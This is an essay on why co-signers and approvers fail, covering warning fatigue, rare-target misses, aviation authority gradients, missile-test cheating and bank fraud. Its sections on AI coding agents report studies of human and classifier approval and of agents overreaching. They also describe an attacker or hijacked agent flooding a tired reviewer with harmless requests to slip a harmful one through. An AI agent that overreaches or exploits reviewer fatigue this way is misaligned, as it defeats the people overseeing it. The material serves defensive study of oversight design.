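A second signer can have the original documents, know the work and be free to refuse, and still approve a bad request unread because the last few hundred were fine. Crews at Minot stopped looking inside missiles for much the same reason. Two effects contribute to this. In habituation, people pay less attention to a check that they repeat often and that almost always passes. In the low-prevalence effect, people tend to miss a target more often when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find one.

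### Warnings people no longer see

People pay less attention to a repeated message within a few viewings. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. It also describes brain scans in which activity in the visual areas dropped markedly the second time people saw a warning.

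The decline continues over weeks of ordinary use. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, found that people heeded permission warnings much less by the end of a three-week field experiment. According to a passage from the team's work in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018), attention recovered somewhat from one day to the next when the researchers withheld the warnings, but not enough to offset the decline across the working week.

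People can even habituate to a warning they have never seen. In the online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, participants who had got used to a frequent non-security notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to obey it. The researchers attribute this to generalisation, in which people treat similar-looking messages alike, rather than to fatigue. An approver could therefore ignore the first dangerous request of the day if it looks like the meeting reminders that came before it.

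### Rare targets

Even airport screeners and radiologists, whose job is to examine images closely, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a classic experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out how searchers change when targets become rare. It looked separately at how well searchers tell targets from harmless items (sensitivity) and how much evidence they want before reporting a target (the criterion). Sensitivity did not change reliably, but the criterion shifted a great deal, so people became more willing to answer that nothing was there. Small studies tended to report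 the largest shifts, so the true average may be smaller.

Suppose a searcher misses 10% of targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless images. If the searcher then demands more evidence before reporting a target, so that false alarms fall to 2%, the standard bell-curve model predicts that misses will rise to 30%, even though the searcher sees as well as before.

Demanding more evidence before flagging a rare target is a bad policy for a co-signer, because approving a bad request does far more harm than refusing a good one. The policy is sensible only when both mistakes are equally harmful. If one request in 1,000 is bad, and approving it does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a good one, the two ratios cancel. The co-signer should then be as suspicious as if half of all requests were bad and both mistakes were equally harmful. But approvers see every day that bad requests are rare,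 and they almost never see the harm that approving one can do.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent this, since Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals. It is also unclear whether a second searcher helps. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite one experiment in which two searchers reduced the effect and another in which they did not. Rarity shifts both people's criteria in the same direction, which is another reason two signers may miss the same thing.

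### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The largest recent measurement of how well people review an AI system's actions comes from the AI company Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and it used to ask the user to approve most of those commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) explains why the company was replacing most of these prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block each command.

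Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it caused no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's response, and Anthropic checked whether its classifier would have blocked the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other cells in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

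| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits habituation, but the 17% is more striking because it means five testers in six approved a dangerous command before they had time to get tired of the prompts. They may have brought the habit from their own work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test machine. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

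The table also suggests that the testers would have added little as a second check on the classifier. They blocked 13.6% of the commands overall but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

There are good reasons to treat the figures cautiously. Anthropic published them to support a change to its own product. The testers had no files or customers of their own to lose, so they may have looked less carefully than someone guarding a live system. Each tester saw one planted command, so the fall during a session comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say how many testers had gone past 50 prompts or whether the vendor placed the command at random.

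The 89% also applies only to clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In those misses, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

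Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Telling people about the danger may not be enough to make them review actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, found that 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Their odds of approving actions without close review were 2.76 times those of other respondents, after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers in safety-critical work also reported less careful approval than others for six of seven types of action.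 These results are self-reported, and the most candid respondents may simply have admitted to more.

### What should a person be asked to sign?

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's command prompts. That does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, 13 times the rate for commands.

A user can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. Anthropic does not say how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, and it did not plant any dangerous ones. The figure is therefore good evidence that people read plans, but weak evidence that they would catch a harmful one.

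Users read plans because plans are infrequent, describe the whole job in ordinary language and concern something they have an opinion about. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares how agents ask for permission, finds that the most informative displays accompany plans and file edits. Most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

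A plan can be sound while a command used to carry it out does something the plan never mentioned. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt left out information the user needed (some cases involved both). For example, a plan to "set up the project" and a prompt to run its setup script both look routine, but approving the script authorises whatever code it contains.

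Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the agent make provisional changes, which become permanent only after the user has seen what actually changed. They built a file system that does this and tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, the changes were still provisional, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

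This way, a person signs off on effects rather than commands. It works only for effects that can be delayed. Reading a password can't be undone, so the system still asks before opening sensitive files. Someone who reviews everything once at the end may also miss one bad change among hundreds of good ones. A co-signer should probably approve the plan first, then the result before it becomes final, and get a separate request for any irreversible step.

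### When reviewing everything catches less

Sending every action to a person looks like the cautious choice. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how it could let more danger through. In his simulation, an automated guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity, C. After that, each further review makes the reviewer less reliable. The chance of catching a dangerous action at review number ℓ is

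r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and only 20% from the 65th onwards. If the guard sends all 125 actions in Turan's test set, nearly half arrive after the reviewer has reached that minimum. If it sends fewer, the reviewer stays alert for longer, but the guard lets some dangerous actions through without review. The best rate lies somewhere between sending every action and sending none.

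| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan notes that this result comes from a model and that nobody has yet fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers. The pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. One person labelled all 125 examples in the test set and chose many of them to be hard. He classed 83 as needing approval or blocking, whereas nearly every request in ordinary use is harmless. When three AI-simulated reviewers labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately on which were risky.

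Two of the assumptions also fit poorly with the experiments. Turan's reviewer never recovers, but Vance's team found that attention partly returns overnight. Turan's reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught 17% early in a session. If real reviewers start that low, sending them fewer requests could at best bring them back to 17%. An organisation would then gain more by giving them requests they can understand.

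### Flooding a tired reviewer

An attacker can exploit fatigue. A known tactic is to set off many alerts so that security analysts overlook the one that matters. With AI agents, the attacker would surround one harmful request with harmless ones. A hijacked agent could produce these requests itself in minutes.

Turan simulated this with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. Under a strict guard that sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews. By then the reviewer misses about 40% of dangerous actions. An attacker who sends more harmless actions first can raise the miss rate to about 80%.

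A guard that sends only 26% of routine actions to the reviewer keeps the reviewer alert for much longer. The attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the chance of success rises above zero, and about 250 to reach the same 80%. This delays the attack but doesn't prevent it, since nothing in the simulation stops the attacker from sending more. It also works only if the guard classifies the harmful request as risky enough to need a person. Limiting how many requests one agent may submit would address the flood of requests more directly.

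### What keeps people looking

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing, which runs commands in a restricted environment to limit the damage they can do, cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. This is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly. An "always allow" button also cuts prompts, but by giving the agent more power.

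Bad requests stay rare even when reviewers get fewer requests. Suppose 2 of 1,000 requests are bad and a filter removes 840 harmless ones. The bad share rises from 0.2% to 1.25%, which is still low enough that searchers miss many targets. An organisation would also need a plan for busy days. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

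Good evidence supports varying the way a request looks. In a field experiment by Vance and colleagues, people who saw warnings that changed their appearance heeded them far more consistently, and their adherence was still high after three weeks. Four variations were enough to sustain attention in the team's research, according to a passage quoted by Boing Boing. However, a new colour or layout only gets people to look, and cannot help them understand a command whose effects are hidden.

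Many organisations require approvers to write down a reason. The evidence that this helps is indirect. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested security dialogs that briefly blocked the risky choice to draw attention to important information, but a pause doesn't require people to explain their decision. In visual search, forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

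Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the tendency to miss rare targets vanished when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect came back when other researchers followed this with a yes-or-no question about whether the chosen item really was a target. Asking a co-signer to name the riskiest part of a request might therefore make them look for it without making them more willing to refuse.

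The evidence for seeded tests is more direct. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students looked for rare letters among similar ones. They found 68.0% of the real targets in ordinary sessions and 75.6% when the researchers planted extra targets and pointed them out afterwards. False alarms did not rise significantly. Airports similarly project pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

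The planted items have to resemble the real danger. In another of these experiments, participants looked for two different letters. When every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. An organisation that tests its signers only with inflated amounts may therefore teach them to catch inflated amounts but not other problems.

Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve detection more than having two people screen each image did, though that is a demanding comparison. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets raised detection but also false alarms.

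Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every image whether they were right strengthened the low-prevalence effect, probably because nearly all of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Signers should therefore hear how they did on the planted requests, but confirming each routine approval could strengthen the effect.

These experiments also planted targets at a high rate. Becker and colleagues planted 50 targets among 250 real trials in their first experiment, or one for every five. An approver who handles 1,000 real requests a week would need 200 fake ones to match that rate, and the experiments do not show whether ten would be enough.

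## Why do junior co-signers give way to senior ones?

A signer who notices that a request is wrong still has to say so, sometimes to the person who decides their pay or promotion. An authority gradient is a difference in rank or standing that makes a team member reluctant to challenge another. Airline cockpits provide some of the best evidence of this, because the law requires a second pilot and public investigators report what crews said before a crash. In Europe, the requirement covers commercial flights by any jet and by any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*).

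### Flying and monitoring

The captain has the final say on an aircraft, and the first officer is second in command. They usually take turns at the controls from one flight to the next. The flying pilot steers, by hand or through the autopilot, while the monitoring pilot reads out checklists and watches both the instruments and the flying pilot. In an example from *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), the monitoring pilot reads out "landing gear", and the flying pilot checks the lights and answers "down, three green".

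The monitoring pilot must also speak unprompted at fixed points. These standard callouts include "one thousand to go" as the aircraft nears the altitude where it should level off, and "unstable" if its speed or descent is outside set limits late in the approach. Because the rule applies to everyone on every flight, a callout from the first officer sounds less like an accusation than a voluntary remark would.

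Taking control is a much bigger step. A captain who wants the controls says "I've got it", and the first officer lets go. Besco, a psychologist and retired American Airlines captain, complained in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots* (1990) that first officers had no universally accepted way to take over from a captain. He wanted something like the fighter pilot's shouted order to turn, which the leader obeys without asking why.

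Many airlines teach a two-communication rule. If the flying pilot doesn't respond properly to two challenges, or to one when the aircraft is far off its intended path, the monitoring pilot assumes the flying pilot is incapacitated and takes over. The rule gives a first officer permission in advance to take over from a captain. But a captain who is wrong but answers confidently may never trigger it.

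### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, were on the same runway at Tenerife in thick fog. When the KLM captain began to move off, his first officer pointed out that they did not have clearance. The captain stopped and told him to ask for it. The controller gave them a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The captain started down the runway anyway, and this time the first officer did not object. The flight engineer, hearing the radio, asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain emphatically said yes, and a few seconds later the aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

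The captain was KLM's head of training for the 747, and about two months earlier he had examined the first officer for his licence to fly it. Spanish investigators suggested that the captain's prestige made it hard for his crew to imagine him making such a mistake. If so, they may have kept quiet out of trust rather than fear. A rule that protects people who object would not help a first officer who has decided that his own objection must be wrong.

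### The accidents of 1978 to 1990

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reviewed 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 that it had blamed at least partly on the crew. In 31 of them, a crew member failed at least once to monitor or challenge another's mistake. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) lists 70 such failures among 302 errors. The NTSB had already identified 53 of the 70 unchallenged mistakes as causes of the accidents.

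First officers accounted for 54 of the 70 failures. The mistakes they let pass were often decisions, such as a captain continuing a bad approach instead of climbing away for another try. Decision errors made up 22% of all the original mistakes but 40% of the unchallenged ones. The NTSB thought these were hard to challenge because a first officer might seem to be questioning the captain's authority. Decisions are also more open to argument than whether a switch is on. Many of the decision errors consisted of failing to act, so there was no obvious moment to speak up.

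The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 cases, although captains fly only about half of all flights. Some of this difference arises because captains steer on the ground and often take over in bad weather. The Board therefore excluded 22 cases in which such circumstances might have put the captain at the controls. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If captains and first officers were equally likely to be flying, the chance of the captain flying in at least 13 of 15 cases would be about 1 in 270.

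The Board declined to draw any conclusion from the imbalance. One possible reason for the imbalance is that correcting a captain means challenging a superior, so it is harder than correcting a first officer. Another is that flying takes attention the captain needs for decisions. The Board cites a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were also flying.

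Junior co-signers may find it harder to object to someone they haven't worked with before. Where the Board had records, 11 of 15 accidents happened on the crew's first day together, and 7 of 16 on their first flight together. At four airlines the Board asked for comparison, only 3% to 11% of flights were a pair's first together. Unfamiliarity is a drawback of rotating partners to prevent collusion. Just over half of the first officers in the accidents were also in their first year in the job, which could have made them less skilled and more deferential.

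These figures cover only flights that ended in accidents. When a first officer speaks up and the captain listens, there is usually no accident to investigate, so the Board could not calculate how often challenges succeed. It also usually could not tell whether a silent pilot had missed the mistake or noticed it and said nothing.

### Captains who pretended to be ill

Simulators can separate the two to some extent, because the experimenter can make the captain's failure obvious. In the early 1970s Harper, Kidera and Cullen, researchers at United Airlines, had captains feign a subtle incapacitation late in an approach. According to later accounts, about a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground because the first officer did not take over in time.

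Training seems to help a great deal with this problem. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* describes a 1984 study at a British airline, which simulated more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations during pilots' routine competency checks. In what the manual calls uncomplicated cases, the second pilot took over successfully 399 times out of 400. But the pilots were being tested and expected something to go wrong, and the figure isn't specific to first officers taking over from captains.

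First officers have also taken over on real flights. In July 2022 the captain of an Airbus A320 became unresponsive a minute after leaving Surabaya in Indonesia, and the first officer landed safely with all 171 passengers unhurt, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Incapacitation After Takeoff*. It is much harder to take over from a captain who is awake, confident and wrong, because that captain still has authority to defer to.

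### Sixty ordinary flights

Dismukes and Berman studied flights that ended safely. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from written procedures, however small. He recorded 899, of which 391 were monitoring failures. The most common was leaving out the "one thousand to go" call or making it only after an automatic chime had sounded. Pilots skipped a required verification 113 times, and only one of these omissions was caught.

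The crews or others, such as air traffic controllers, corrected only 18% of all the departures. The rate depended on who was monitoring whom.

| Who departed from procedure | Who could correct it | Share corrected by that person |
|---|---|---|
| Captain, flying | First officer, monitoring | 12.1% |
| First officer, flying | Captain, monitoring | 27.9% |
| Captain, monitoring | First officer, flying | 8.5% |
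| First officer, monitoring | Captain, flying | 6.2% |

Monitoring captains corrected the flying pilot more than twice as often as monitoring first officers did. This fits an authority gradient, but captains may also notice more because they have more experience. When the flying pilot did the correcting, first officers corrected slightly more often than captains, though both rates were very low.

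Dismukes and Berman point out that a first officer who mentions every trivial slip will make the cockpit tense, and a captain who does so will seem to micromanage. Some silence is therefore reasonable. In the 31 flights they examined for the consequences of deviations from procedure, 89% of the deviations had no discernible effect, and they estimate that crews carried out well over 99% of steps correctly.

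Silence about an unstable approach is harder to excuse, because airline rules set a height, either 1,000 or 500 feet, at which the crew must give up the landing if the aircraft is still not stable. Berman saw 11 unstable approaches. Two crews corrected the problem before that height and one climbed away. The other eight landed, one of them too far along the runway. None of the monitoring pilots said exactly what was wrong, for example that the aircraft was 20 knots too fast. An objective limit should spare a junior pilot an argument, but it did not work in these eight cases, where the two pilots had to enforce it on themselves.

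One observer made all these judgements, and the crews knew he was watching. They may have been more careful than usual, in which case the true rates of omission are higher.

### Teaching crews to object

Airlines responded to accidents like Tenerife with crew resource management, which trains crews to use all the information and people available to them. It began in the United States around 1980 and spread to most large airlines. It teaches captains to invite challenges and first officers to make them.

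One technique is to teach first officers a sequence of increasingly forceful steps, so that they have options between hinting at a problem and openly defying the captain. On a bad approach, the first officer might begin with a fact ("we're twenty knots fast"), then state a worry ("I'm not comfortable with this"), then give an instruction ("go around") and finally take the controls. The captain knows the sequence too, and can tell from the wording how serious the objection is.

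Changing who does which job can also help. In poor visibility, some airlines have the first officer fly the approach while the captain monitors and takes over for the landing once the runway is in sight. The pilot with more authority then does the checking, so corrections go from senior to junior.

Airlines can also make speaking up a duty. American Airlines had a rule, more than 25 years old when Besco quoted it, that first officers must tell the captain at once if they think the aircraft is in danger. The captain could ignore the advice, but the first officer had to keep giving it. Besco says this protected first officers from official reprisals and took away captains' power to silence them. Such a rule also lets a first officer say "I have to tell you this" without implying that the captain is incompetent.

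The evidence that this training prevents accidents is modest. In 2001 the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of it. Pilots generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that it is hard to compare trained crews with untrained ones. *Human Factors*, a review by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that pilots' performance contributed to only about 30% of the major American airlines' accidents that the NTSB investigated in detail from 1983 to 1995. Aircraft, weather forecasting and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

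The effects of training can also fade. The NTSB quotes the US aviation regulator's warning that attitudes tend to return to their former levels without repeated training. Dismukes and Berman still found the gap between captains and first officers about 25 years after the training began. This doesn't prove that the training failed, since the gap may once have been much wider.

The NTSB recommended practising challenges in the simulator, and suggested having the flying pilot make a mistake on purpose. This tests whether people speak up, whereas a written test can only show whether they would notice the mistake.

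### Who counts as the second person in the cockpit?

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit during the cruise. The first officer locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and the person inside could override the emergency entry code.

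Within days, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. US airlines already did this by having a flight attendant come in when one pilot went to the lavatory. In 2016 EASA let airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks, and in 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule.

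Supporters of the rule argue that a flight attendant can open the door, call for help and perhaps deter a pilot who would act only if alone. Critics replied that the door would stay open longer and more people would have access to the cockpit, which could help an attacker. A flight attendant also generally can't tell whether a pilot has set the autopilot wrongly, and works under that pilot's authority. Under US Air Force rules, the attendant would not count as one of the two people, just as an unqualified visitor to a no-lone zone does not. The attendant can therefore act as a witness but not as a check on the pilot's decisions, though a witness may still be useful against a pilot who wants to be alone.

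Pilots very rarely crash airliners deliberately, so nobody has good evidence on which risk is greater, and either answer relies on judgement.

### Flying the cruise with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone on long flights while the other sleeps, so that airlines would need fewer pilots. The cruise is usually the quietest part of a flight, and the autopilot does most of the flying. EASA paid for a research project to find out whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency concluded in June 2025 that it could not recommend going ahead without more research and new technology.

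EASA lists five concerns: detecting that a pilot is incapacitated, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks, and needs such as going to the lavatory. Only the loss of cross-checks is about pilots checking each other, and the others are mostly about having somebody awake and able to fly. EASA's conclusion is therefore better evidence for keeping a spare pilot than for the value of a second opinion. EASA also concluded only that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with today's cockpits, not that one pilot is dangerous.

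In the simulator tests, crews found it hard to work as a team again after an emergency woke the resting pilot. The procedure required that pilot to wait until the grogginess had passed, but Rutten and colleagues report that most participants struggled to follow it, and thought it especially unrealistic when the resting pilot was the captain. A captain who had just woken could therefore be the pilot least fit to decide and still have the most authority. The researchers wrote the report as contractors, so it does not necessarily express EASA's view, and the manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to help a lone pilot.

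### When the co-signer depends on the requester

The KLM first officer had recently taken an examination set by the captain he needed to correct. Co-signers outside aviation can be in a similar position, even without uniforms that show their rank. A payments clerk may have to approve an instruction from a director, and a Qualified Person is paid by the company that wants to sell the batch. In each case, refusing carries a personal risk for the signer that approving usually does not.

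Unlike a first officer, whose silence lets the aircraft carry on, a co-signer who says nothing holds up the payment. This puts pressure on the co-signer to sign, and a director waiting for the money can apply that pressure simply by asking what the delay is.

The right fix depends on whether co-signers fail to notice bad requests or fail to refuse them. If a junior co-signer notices 60 of 100 bad requests but refuses only half of those, 30 are stopped. Training that raised the number noticed to 80 would stop 40 if the co-signer still refused only half. Making it safe to refuse every bad request the co-signer notices would stop 60 without any more training. An organisation can test which problem it has by planting faulty requests, some under a senior person's name and some under a junior person's. If co-signers catch fewer of the senior person's, lack of skill is not the main problem.

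Aviation's remedies carry over best when they don't rely on courage. Organisations can have the senior person check the junior one's work wherever possible. When the junior person has to do the checking, someone outside the requester's chain of command should assess them and set their pay. Refusals should go to that outsider, so that the requester can't get approval by repeating the request. Fixed limits should stop the action automatically, because Berman's crews were free to ignore their limits and mostly did.

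An AI system has no rank, but it can make requests on behalf of someone who does. If an agent places orders for the head of a department, a junior employee who refuses one is in effect refusing the head of the department. The employee may also depend on the system itself, for example if it scores how quickly staff clear requests or if their manager treats every refusal as a delay to a project the company is proud of. Crews can also defer to automation because they assume it is right, as the crew at Tenerife may have assumed of their captain. Keeping the agent's owner out of the co-signer's appraisal would deal with the co-signer's dependence on the owner. To deal with dependence on the system, the company would have to prevent both the agent and its owner from seeing or setting the measures by which it judges the co-signer.

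## When do two signers cheat together?

Two signers collude when both want a bad request to go through, or when each would rather protect the other than stop it. Outsiders still see two signatures, so they have less reason to look further. Collusion differs from a junior co-signer giving way to a senior one, because the junior would usually be glad if somebody else stopped the request.

### The missile officers at Malmstrom

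In 2013 Air Force criminal investigators were looking into illegal drug use by two young officers at a California base. According to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*, the officers' phones held messages to or from 11 others at six more bases. One of those bases was Malmstrom in Montana, whose crews are responsible for 150 Minuteman III missiles. Investigators searched the phones of missile officers there and found answers to the monthly proficiency tests.

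The first count, in January 2014, was 34 officers. One had sent answers to 16 others, and another 17 admitted knowing about it, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. By late March investigators had implicated 100, about half of the roughly 200 missile officers at Malmstrom. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led the command, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) that four officers were at the centre of the ring. They shared the material by text message and photograph, and one photograph was of a classified answer. The phones showed possible cheating from November 2011 to November 2013.

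Another general reviewed 88 of the cases and upheld 79. Breaking Defense's *UPDATED* gives the breakdown.

| What the officer did | Number |
|---|---|
| Received answers | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |
| Knew and did not report it | 5 |

The Air Force found out only because of the drug inquiry. If each of the 79 had independently had a 5% chance of reporting the others, the chance that all of them kept quiet would have been under 2%. But their decisions to keep quiet were probably not independent, since most would have had to report themselves as well.

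The Air Force removed nine commanders and senior officers, nearly the whole operational chain of command at Malmstrom, and the head of the missile wing resigned. Investigators concluded that none of the commanders had taken part or known about this particular cheating, and the Air Force punished them for poor oversight. But in the investigators' survey of missile officers, 60.2% agreed to some extent that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour, and another 10.4% declined to answer. One crew member said that "leadership pretends that cheating is not happening". This does not prove that the commanders knew, because the survey measured what officers believed, and "improper behaviour" could mean something less serious than texting answers.

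### A pass mark of 90% and a demand for 100%

Missile officers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. They needed 90% to pass, but their leaders wanted 100% and in some cases decided promotions on scores alone. Commanders had little other evidence to judge crews by, because a crew that does its job well underground produces no visible results.

An officer who knows the material well enough to get any question right 98% of the time will pass 99.7% of the tests but get a perfect score on only 55% of them. The chance of three perfect scores in a month is 16%, so without help even an excellent officer would fail to get all three in most months.

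This explains why people who could have passed honestly cheated anyway. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that "these missileers didn't cheat to pass", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The results when the Air Force made its missile officers retake the exam support her. The magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 95.6% of the 472 officers who retook it passed, in line with past averages. But that figure covers all three missile bases, so it does not show how the officers at Malmstrom did.

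Loyalty made the cheating easier to justify. Officers worked in pairs but sat the tests alone. The investigators found that crew commanders felt pressure to help their less experienced deputies. Instructors on the initial training course had led some students to expect help with tests when they reached their bases. Commanders took the tests as a group to check that they were fair, and some crews saw this as the same kind of help. The investigators wrote that leaders pressed for high scores while tacitly condoning those who "take care of" weaker colleagues.

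Outside reviewers whom the defence secretary had asked to examine all the nuclear forces also concluded that tests meant to measure competence had become tests that could decide a career (Department of Defense, 2014). They found the same pattern in a separate cheating case at a Navy training unit for nuclear reactor operators in Charleston, where sailors needed the qualification to reach a senior rank. Sailors told the reviewers that when too many people passed, the examiners made the tests harder so that outsiders wouldn't think them lax.

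General Wilson put more weight on the four ringleaders. He said the affair would probably never have happened without them, and three of the four were also under investigation over drugs. But three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, the most junior officers. A retired Air Force officer pointed out to the Observer-Reporter that they had more likely adopted existing habits than invented them.

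All three bases had the pressure for perfect scores, but investigators found cheating only at Malmstrom. If the other two were honest, pressure can't be the whole explanation, but the evidence that they were honest is weak. The phone messages investigators followed did not lead to the other bases. Otherwise, investigators relied on interviews and on asking every crew member to disclose any knowledge of cheating, which nobody at Malmstrom had volunteered for two years.

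### Exams and launch keys

No officer at Malmstrom turned a key improperly, and Wilson said the cheating never put the safety or security of the weapons at risk. An officer who received the answers may also know the procedures well. The case is therefore not evidence that two officers would launch a missile without orders, which would be a far graver crime and would require the cooperation of other launch centres.

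Cheating together on tests does matter for the ordinary checks, where the Two-Person Concept depends on each officer noticing and reporting the other's mistakes. Two people who have swapped test answers can each end the other's career, so if one later sees the other skip a step, reporting it invites questions about both of them. They have also already kept quiet to protect a colleague. There is no evidence that this led anyone to hide a mistake with a weapon.

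### Guarantees that never reached the books

In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-owned banks, told the stock exchanges that it had found about $1.8 billion of fraudulent transactions at a single branch in Mumbai. The estimate later rose to about $2 billion. Indian investigators allege that a deputy manager and a junior colleague spent years issuing unauthorised guarantees to companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi and his uncle Mehul Choksi. Both businessmen have denied wrongdoing.

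The guarantees were called letters of undertaking. An importer who needs dollars to pay a foreign supplier can borrow them from an overseas branch of another Indian bank, and in the letter the importer's own bank promises to repay the loan if the importer doesn't. The lenders received these promises as SWIFT messages from Punjab National Bank, so they had little reason to doubt them.

On paper, the bank had several safeguards. It was supposed to issue a guarantee only within a credit limit it had approved, or against cash from the customer. One employee was supposed to enter the SWIFT message and another to approve it. Staff were also supposed to record the guarantee in the bank's main accounting system, where other employees and auditors could see it.

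The two-person step offered no protection if, as investigators allege, the people who carried it out were working together. The accounting system should have exposed them, but it had no automatic link to SWIFT. An employee had to copy each guarantee from one system to the other, so the conspirators could hide one by leaving it out, without having to delete records as the thieves at Bangladesh Bank did. New guarantees raised the money to pay off old ones as they fell due, so lenders had no missed payments to alert them.

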